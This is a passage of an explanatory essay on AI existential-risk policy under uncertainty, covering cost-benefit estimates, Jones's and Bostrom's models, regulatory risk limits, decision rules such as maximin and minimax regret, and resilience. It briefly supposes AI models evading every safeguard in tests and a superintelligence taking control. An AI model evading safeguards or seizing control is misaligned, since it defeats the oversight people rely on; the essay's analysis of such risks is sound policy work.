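The probability of catastrophe doesn't appear in this formula, only the change in it. Gowers, who came to the subject as an outsider, gives an example. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is true whether the risk falls from 20% to 19.9% or from 2% to 1.9%. (Gowers must mean 0.1 percentage points. Removing a thousandth of a 10% risk would save only about 820,000.)

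Suppose the risk is 20%, and a country with no leading AI company bans the training of advanced models. Companies elsewhere carry on as before, so the risk stays at 20%. The ban saves nobody, and the country loses whatever its own researchers would have achieved, as it would if the risk were 50%.

The level of risk still matters indirectly, because it limits how much an act can reduce it. No act can cut a risk of 0.12% by 0.2 percentage points. A measure that removes a twentieth of the risk cuts it by 1 point when the risk is 20%, but by only 0.1 points when it is 2%.

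Shulman and Thornley use the formula to assess a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the programme to cost the United States less than $400 billion, and assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

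The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what people know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. The programme would not pay for itself if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

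Work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. Under the same values, that part alone would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

### When it is right to spend nothing

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much a country should spend if its people care only about themselves. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

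In the main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

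Spending on safety is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of it. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys about $3 worth in the main case. It would buy only 60 cents' worth if spending were a fifth as effective, or 30 cents' worth if the risk were 0.1%, and in either case the best policy would be to spend nothing. At a risk of 20%, it would buy about $60 worth, so spending could be far less effective and still be worthwhile. But if no amount of money could lower the risk, it would be best to spend nothing even at 20%.

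These spending estimates are very uncertain, because nobody knows how much each dollar would reduce the risk. Jones assumes that AI researchers and governments could use several percent of GDP productively. That is far from certain, because the field has few trained people.

### Forecasts that already include a response

Jones's 1% is the risk if nobody does anything about it. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe instead try to account for what people will do. Some of the optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action.

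Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% without new safeguards, is sure that governments will adopt them, and expects them to halve the risk. The forecaster will say 10%. A minister who cancels the safeguards because 10% seems tolerable would raise the risk to 20%. Another minister might assume that the safeguards would halve the 10% and conclude that they reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, when the forecaster expects them to reduce it by 10. Before using a forecast to judge a policy, people need to ask what the probability would be with the policy and without it.

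### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Halting AI would also mean giving up its benefits. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the paper's model, advanced AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If people's prospects are worth 95 without AI and 100 with it if they survive, they should accept a risk of at most 5%.

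The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2 or above, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, a year of life at today's American living standards is worth 6 units, and a year of infinite consumption would be worth only 7.

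So even infinite wealth could justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% would deliver half of that gain anyway, which brings the limit down to 7.1%. Jones calculates these limits for several cases:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
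| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also cures enough disease to extend life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This raises the limits because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't quickly lose their value in the model.

A 10% risk is therefore acceptable in the top row, but in the other two rows it is acceptable only if AI lengthens lives. People who agree on the probability can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much AI would improve life. Jones adds that poor people should be more willing than rich people to accept the risk, because they have more to gain from growth.

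Small changes in the risk can matter too. In a simpler version of the model with log utility, AI brings 10% growth a year but also a risk of extinction each year people use it. If that risk is 1%, they should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but if it is 2%, they should never start.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Jones's main model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) studies that choice for people alive today. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without much better medicine.

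The simplest version offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. People have an average of 40 years left to live, but if superintelligence made everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

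Waiting can be better than either choice if researchers use the time to make AI safer. The cost is that some people die in the meantime. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
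| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

For each year that an AI's launch is delayed, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying. At a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points a year. If safety work doesn't lower the risk at all, waiting only means that more people die before the launch. The best delay therefore depends as much on the speed of safety research as on the risk, and nobody has measured that speed.

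The results also change if people care less about years in the distant future. If the starting risk is 50% and safety doesn't improve, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the answer from launching immediately to never launching. Bostrom generally favours moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most by testing the real system. But he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

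### Do future generations count?

Bostrom acknowledges that his limit of 97% leaves out everyone not yet born. Haggstrom objects that this omission makes the results reckless. He also objects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after they die. A 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of humanity give each person the same chance of dying, but only the first could end the human future. Jones treats the two as equivalent in his model and notes that many people would not.

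Counting future people usually makes extinction look worse, but Jones found that it can also raise the acceptable risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, placing more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, placing more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all future generations would live longer too.

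The exception assumes that people would never get those longer lives without taking the gamble now. If waiting only postpones them, the result reverses. Suppose humanity could last a million years, and safer AI would bring the same benefits a century later. Waiting would give up one ten-thousandth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today would reach a very different answer, since most of them would die during that century.

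The case for cheap precautions doesn't depend on how much weight we give future generations. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the years of life their programme would save belong to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to those people alone is worth $517 billion, more than the programme costs. They warn that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose their support.

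### Reasons that citizens can accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority. But they object to acting on such a figure because of a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They point out that a government that restricts people owes them an explanation, unlike a person who offers odds on a horse race.

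For example, a government might forbid companies to release AI models that anyone can download and modify. Small firms and researchers who rely on those models would bear most of the burden. They could fairly ask why, and "a group of experts said 10%" would be a poor answer if other experts said 0.1% and nobody could show who was right.

One reply is that allowing AI development also imposes on people without their agreement, since a company that builds superintelligence endangers billions of people if the risk is real. Haggstrom thinks such a company should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. (Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.) The belief that AI is safe enough to build is also controversial among reasonable people.

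This reply weakens the principle as an argument for leaving AI companies alone. Liberal states don't usually wait for everyone to agree about a danger before restricting the people who impose it on others. But the reply doesn't establish that a halt is justified, because delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and a very sick person might want to take a risk that a healthy one would refuse.

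Governments can avoid part of this dispute by choosing measures that people have other reasons to support. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that costly has about a 1% chance of happening each year, lowering that chance to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year. Someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd can therefore still support better vaccines and earlier detection, which would also help against a virus designed with AI. There are fewer such reasons to halt AI development, so a halt needs a more direct justification.

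### What safety regulators tolerate

Regulators in other industries already limit the risks that companies can impose on the public. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The limit for a single accident that kills 50 or more people is a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year.

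A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. That is 100 times the British limit for risk to an individual and 50 times the limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year. This is below the limit for an individual but 50 times the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable, so a company that imposed such a risk would have to take every reasonable precaution.

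The comparison has two weaknesses. The limits are meant for risks that engineers can estimate from tests, models and records of failures, and no one can estimate the risk of extinction from AI that way. AI might also bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant. But the uncertainty wouldn't excuse a company in these industries. The operator of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe enough before starting it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

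### What makes sense at both 2% and 20%

AI safety research is worth funding whether the risk of catastrophe is 2% or 20%. The $10 billion for AI in Shulman and Thornley's programme would pay for itself if it removed only about a thousandth of a 2% risk. Research also helps people find out which figure is closer to the truth, and this is most useful when new evidence could easily change their estimates.

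Monitoring is valuable for the same reason. In one version of Bostrom's model, people don't know how dangerous a system is and learn from repeated tests. They launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. The tests improve the expected result only if those in charge are willing to change their plans. Preparation, such as stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, helps with dangers that exist whatever happens with AI.

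These measures could still do harm. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), selfish developers accept greater risks than is rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. A technique that makes AI somewhat safer could persuade a reckless company to launch much sooner. This is a reason to choose projects carefully, but it hardly justifies doing no research.

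The case for halting AI development needs more than a probability. In Jones's table, a 2% risk is already too high for a society with a risk aversion of 3 if AI brings only faster growth, while a 20% risk is acceptable for one close to log utility. Supporters of a halt also have to assume that other developers will stop and that people will use the time to make AI safer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival developers and gives these probabilities of a global catastrophe, depending on how long AI's takeoff would last at full speed:

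| Who pauses | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both, for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both, for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Only the leader, for about 12 months at most | 29% | 49% |

The exact figures depend on the risks the model assumes, but the gap between a joint pause and a pause by one side is large. In the model, the leader can't wait longer than about a year without being overtaken.

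A failed halt could increase the danger. Bostrom warns that AI work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or that computers might keep improving during a halt and let companies advance very suddenly once it ended. Suppose a proposed halt has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 5 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 10. On average, it would raise the risk by 1 point. Someone who thinks the current risk is 20% should still oppose that halt, though they might support one with better enforcement.

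Racing ahead needs its own assumptions. A company may argue that a more dangerous rival will build superintelligence if it doesn't. Suppose the careful company would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival 25%, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 20%. If the careful company races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, but the hurry adds 5 points to the danger from either company. The overall risk becomes

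0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%

So racing makes things worse in this case, even though the rival is more dangerous. It would help only if hurrying added less than 3 points.

A company may also count only its own losses when deciding whether to launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race between two developers with the choice of a planner who counts the losses of both. If there is a 20% chance of ruin and the cost of building is negligible, the planner would launch only if the gain from success were at least half of what each developer would lose in ruin. A developer that ignored its rival's loss would launch for half that gain. Neither calculation includes the rest of humanity, whose losses would raise the required gain much further.

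## How can one decide when no single probability can be defended?

A planner who weighs expected gains against expected losses needs a probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the evidence fits anything from 1% to 30% has no single figure to use, and the best policy at 1% may not be the best at 30%. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this situation, some of which use no probabilities. The rules still depend on judgements about which futures are possible and how bad each would be.

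### Three policies and three worlds

Suppose a government can let AI companies continue as they are, make them add strong safeguards, or pause development until researchers know more. It doesn't know which of three worlds it is in. In the easy world, AI is safe whatever the government does. In the fixable world, AI causes a catastrophe unless companies add safeguards or researchers use a pause to find them. In the hard world, safeguards fail, but a pause has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

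| | Easy world | Fixable world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add safeguards | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 | 30 |

These scores are illustrative. A catastrophe scores 0, and getting the full benefits of AI without a catastrophe scores 100. Safeguards lower the score by 2 points. A pause lowers it by 40, because people go without the benefits for years. In the hard world, a pause prevents catastrophe only half the time, so its expected score is half of 60, or 30.

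Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend starting with the one step that nearly all decision theorists accept, which is to drop any policy if another does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. For example, a pause during which nobody worked on safety would score 60, 0 and 0, so continuing would beat it in the easy world and match it in the others. This step eliminates none of the three policies in the table, because each is the best in one world. Dominitz and Manski hold that there are reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining policies, but no single best one.

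These are the results of five rules. Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe if companies continue as they are, and the expected values divide it equally between the fixable and hard worlds.

| Rule and what it compares | Continue | Safeguards | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, *p* = 1% | 99.0 | 97.5 | 59.9 | Continue |
| Expected value, *p* = 10% | 90.0 | 93.1 | 58.5 | Safeguards |
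| Expected value, *p* = 30% | 70.0 | 83.3 | 55.5 | Safeguards |
| Maximin (worst score) | 0 | 0 | 30 | Pause |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 98 | 30 | 40 | Safeguards |
| Hurwicz (average of best and worst) | 50 | 49 | 45 | Continue |
| Maximin expected utility, *p* from 1% to 30% | 70.0 | 83.3 | 55.5 | Safeguards |

Safeguards have a higher expected value than continuing once *p* exceeds about 4%. Someone whose range is 5% to 30% can therefore choose safeguards on that basis without narrowing it, but someone whose range is 1% to 30% needs to narrow it first, because it includes values on both sides of 4%.

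Maximin picks the policy whose worst score is highest. Here it picks a pause, which never scores below 30, and it would do so even if the hard world had only a one-in-a-billion chance. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, says maximin decisions are often too conservative.

A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and that of the best policy for that world. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Continuing has a largest regret of 98 points, because it scores that much less than safeguards in the fixable world. The largest regret for a pause is 40 points, compared with continuing in the easy world, and for safeguards it is 30, compared with a pause in the hard world. The rule therefore picks safeguards. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people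 sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking policies by a weighted average of their best and worst scores, as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. With equal weights, continuing wins narrowly. If the best score gets less than about 43% of the weight, a pause wins. Safeguards can't win at any weight, because they have the same worst score as continuing and a lower best score. The rule leaves out the fixable world, where safeguards prevent the catastrophe.

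Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*, still use probabilities, but a set of them rather than one, like the range in an imprecise credence. Their rule calculates each policy's expected value under every probability in the set and judges the policy by the lowest result. For *p* between 1% and 30%, every policy's expected value is lowest at 30%, and safeguards have the highest value there, so the rule favors them.

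That result relies on dividing *p* equally between the fixable and hard worlds. If the government has no idea how to divide it, the lowest expected value for safeguards is 68.6, which occurs when the whole 30% belongs to the hard world, where safeguards are useless. Continuing scores 70 however the 30% is divided, so the rule picks continuing. A rule meant to be cautious therefore rejects a safeguard with little downside because nobody can be sure it works. If the set includes every possible way of dividing probability among the three worlds, the rule becomes maximin and picks the pause.

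### Which worlds belong in the table?

Rules without probabilities are also sensitive to how people describe the possibilities. The hard world in the table combines two cases, one in which a pause works and one in which it fails. If we list them separately, the scores are:

| | Easy | Fixable | Hard, pause works | Hard, pause fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add safeguards | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 |
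| Pause | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Nothing about AI has changed, and the expected values are the same. But every policy now has a worst score of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret now favors the pause instead of safeguards, because the largest regret from safeguards rises from 30 to 60 while that from the pause stays at 40. The principle of indifference has the same weakness.

Someone also has to decide which worlds are possible enough to include. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, think a yes or no is too rigid. They give each possible world a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it should be included, and the decision rules weight each world by its degree. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so a person can change one without changing the others. Dominitz and Manski found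 that weighted expected value and weighted minimax regret always passed three tests of reasonableness, one of which is ignoring worlds with zero membership, but that weighted maximin often failed.

In the four-world table, suppose every world has full membership except the one where only a pause works. Weighted minimax regret selects safeguards if that world's membership is below two-thirds, and the pause if it is above. This method lets people partly include a world, where the usual rules require them to include or exclude it entirely, but worried and sceptical people would probably disagree about the membership as they do about the probability.

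No list of possible futures can be complete, so Dominitz and Manski add a "residual" world for whatever nobody has thought of. They set limits on how good or bad each policy could be in that world, without giving the world a probability. A government might assume that surprises do less damage when technology changes slowly. This assumption would favour a pause, although a critic could reply that a world without advanced AI would be less able to handle an unexpected pandemic.

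### What the precautionary principle requires

Many people think uncertainty about a catastrophe is itself a reason for caution. Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, found that versions of this idea share a structure: if there is a certain level of evidence that an activity could cause a certain kind of damage, decision makers should take a certain precaution. The versions differ in the kind of damage, the level of evidence and the precaution they specify.

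The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference, contains a mild version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about AI, but it doesn't determine how much to do. A strict version would ban any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its supporters prove it safe.

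The main objection to the strict version is that it can forbid every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein develops this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Building advanced AI might kill everyone. Delaying it might leave people without a cure for an engineered plague, or let a less careful country build it first. Nobody can prove either course is safe, so the strict principle forbids both. People who think it clearly supports a pause are usually considering only the dangers of building.

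*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the two mistakes governments could make about a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, their countries lose the benefits of AI and may fall behind countries that didn't sign or don't comply. In this comparison, only refusing leads to extinction, so the precautionary principle favours the treaty. But a country that didn't sign could also build a superintelligence that kills everyone, so extinction could follow even if other governments sign.

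Requiring more evidence before the precautionary principle applies would stop it from forbidding everything. A government could take precautions only against dangers that are reasonably likely, but it would then need at least a rough probability, and the principle was supposed to work without one. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds a similar problem with a proposed ban on creating AI systems that might be conscious. People can't agree on which systems might be conscious because they disagree even about how uncertain to be.

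Sunstein instead proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probability is unknown. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, concludes that this principle would justify acting on existential risk without conclusive evidence. The principle supports some regulation, but countries would still have to choose between safeguards and a pause.

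### When is maximin reasonable?

Maximin would be absurd as a rule for everyday life, since any car journey could end in death. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, builds on Rawls and arrives at four conditions:

1. The decision makers have no reliable probabilities.
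2. They care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes nobody could accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic possibilities.

AI meets the third condition, because extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone. It only partly meets the first, because although nobody can justify a precise probability, the evidence is good enough to rule out one in a trillion, and maximin ignores even that. The fourth is disputed. Most of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or more, which is hard to dismiss as fantasy, though some well-informed sceptics do.

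The second condition is the hardest to meet, because people with a fatal disease may care a great deal about what AI could do for medicine. A pause also can't guarantee a minimum if it might fail, as it does in the last column of the four-world table. Maximin is therefore a much weaker argument against AI development in general than against a reckless launch when a safer route to the same benefits exists.

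### Testing plans instead of predicting

Robust decision making, a method Robert Lempert helped develop, uses computers to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Analysts first list the goals, the available plans and the assumptions they are unsure about. A computer then runs each plan under thousands of combinations of those assumptions. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test the plan again.

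In the three-world table, safeguards fail only in the hard world. An analyst would look for an early sign of that world, known as a signpost, such as tests showing that new models keep evading every safeguard. The government could adopt an adaptive plan, which adds safeguards now and pauses if the sign appears. If the sign always appears in time, this plan scores 98, 98 and 30. It does at least as well as safeguards and the original pause in every world, and its largest regret is 2 points. Continuing still has a higher expected value than the adaptive plan when *p* is 1%.

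Signposts are less useful if they appear or are noticed late. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in. If the sign has only a 50% chance of appearing in time, the adaptive plan scores 15 in the hard world, and an immediate pause is again the maximin choice. A government would also need to agree in advance on its response, because by the time a sign appears, companies and voters may have strong reasons to explain it away.

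Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies already have internal triggers of this kind but don't prepare companies, governments and infrastructure operators to respond together. He proposes a public registry where each would file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. Badly chosen triggers would cause false alarms, which weaken trust, or missed alarms, which let harm build up. Companies have little incentive to prepare, because they would bear most of the costs while everyone shared the benefits.

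Users of robust decision making often look for a plan that does well enough in as many futures as possible, an approach called robust satisficing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the reasons for this approach and uses them to choose among several ways of stating the rule. Which plan the rule favors depends on what counts as "well enough". In the three-world table, only the pause passes in all three worlds if the standard is 25 points. With a standard of 90, safeguards pass in two worlds, continuing passes in one and the pause passes in none. Counting futures also gives each one equal weight, so an analyst who generates many versions of the easy world will make continuing look more robust.

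### Applications to AI policy

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI, though mostly on questions narrower than extinction. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applied robust decision making to economic growth and inequality. It tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures, which varied in how quickly automation spread and how much it raised productivity. It measured each package's regret and how often the package achieved the desired results.

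All the best packages strongly encouraged companies to improve processes they had already automated, whatever the policy's goal. Whether to encourage companies to automate new tasks depended mainly on how difficult that was and how fast automation would spread without help. Sytsma also found that the higher the growth target, the fewer policies could reach it. The study doesn't cover catastrophe, but it shows that the method can find one recommendation that holds in nearly every future and identify the few facts on which the other choices depend.

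Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies minimax regret to a problem closer to p(doom). In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A regulator must set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities and chooses the shares that minimize the largest regret across them. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe without intervention.

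In ten of the 13 possibilities, safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. Under the main limit on how much service customers could lose, the regulator's ignorance added no more than 0.15 percentage points to the risk in any of these ten. In the other three, safety research also speeds up AI development, and ignorance could add up to 5.9 points. So a regulator in this model would gain more from finding out whether safety research speeds up AI than from measuring exactly how productive that research is.

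A policy can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. In one of the ten cases, AI remains dangerous after it reaches its final level of ability, and the regulator's chosen shares left a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. The regret was tiny because no other feasible choice of fixed shares would have done much better. In the last column of the four-world table, every policy has zero regret because the catastrophe happens under all of them. A government can use minimax regret to choose the best option on its list, but not to find out whether the list needs more options.

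*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know what an AI company is learning about its own technology. The company can learn by expanding the technology, which is irreversible, or by waiting. It also cares too little about harm to others, or expects an unusually large share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can expand in each period and changes as public evidence arrives. This holds however the company learns. But the regulator sets the cap using a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the guarantee doesn't cover uncertainty about that probability.

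*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, points out that any fixed rule sets one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A government that sets a maximum risk can't also promise when AI will arrive, and if it sets a date instead, it can't promise how dangerous AI will be by then.

### Resilience and its limits

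Since experts disagree so much, some researchers recommend measures that would help whether the risk is 0.1% or 30%. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they think society must be able to cope with misuse even if the leading companies make their own models safe.

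RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience, which it defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. It does so because experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress and how dangerous it will be. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds a political reason. If governments don't invest in resilience through ordinary policymaking, they may later have to impose extraordinary restrictions on AI, which would be more burdensome and less effective.

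Resilience may appeal to many people partly because the term is vague. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* collected views from more than 50 experts, who didn't fully agree on a definition. Some meant recovering from an AI agent's mistakes, while others meant not depending on a single model. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, and how much that lowers the risk of catastrophe will depend on which of these it funds.

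A more serious objection is that measures which help in every future are often cheap and mild, and may do little in the worst futures. Vaccine factories and secure hospitals would save many lives in a pandemic or a cyberattack. They would do much less against a superintelligence that had taken control, and nobody can recover from extinction. Mengesha, who wants far more preparation for failures, still thinks prevention gives the best expected value against existential risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a partial answer by recommending two standards for choosing measures: their value across many futures and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. The second standard addresses the worst futures, but a severe danger might have no low-cost protection.

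A costly policy can still be the robust choice if the regret from doing too little is large enough. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied minimax regret to 100 climate model structures and found that it favoured faster cuts in emissions.

The ranking of a pause also depends on how much of AI's benefits it would give up. If it gave up only a tenth instead of 40%, it would score 90, 90 and 45 in the three-world table. Minimax regret would then favor the pause over safeguards, and so would expected value once *p* passed about 30%. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) roughly estimates that forgoing autonomous AI agents until 2045, while still using AI as a tool, would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP. By Jones's figures for the value of a life, a fall of roughly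 1 to 3 percentage points in everyone's risk of death would be worth that much. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree about whether it would reduce risk by this amount, which can't be settled by a decision rule.

### When even the direction is unknown

All of these rules assume that people know roughly what each policy would do in each world. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) asks what follows if they can't tell whether an act's long-run effects would be good or bad overall. Helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may slightly change when they conceive children, and so who exists for the rest of history. Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless because nobody has more reason to expect good distant effects from helping than from not helping, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

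Greaves calls the harder cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have some reasons to expect an act's long-run effects to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, distributing bed nets against malaria saves children's lives, but it also affects the future size of the population, and people disagree about whether that would make the future better or worse. They can't assume that these effects cancel out, because the reasons on each side are specific and possibly strong.

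Much of AI policy looks like this, because safety techniques and halts can both backfire. The earlier example assigned probabilities to a halt lowering the risk by 5 percentage points or raising it by 10. People who can't assign those probabilities can't say whether the halt would lower the risk on average. Under maximin expected utility, they would reject the halt because it might raise the risk by 10 points, but only if they treat the risk without a halt as known.

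Inaction also has long-run effects that nobody can trace, so doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem. Research can sometimes reveal the direction of an effect, such as whether better safety techniques lead companies to launch sooner. People who care mostly about those alive today face less of this uncertainty than people who care about the next million years, since the effects of a vaccine programme are much easier to foresee over 20 years than over a thousand.
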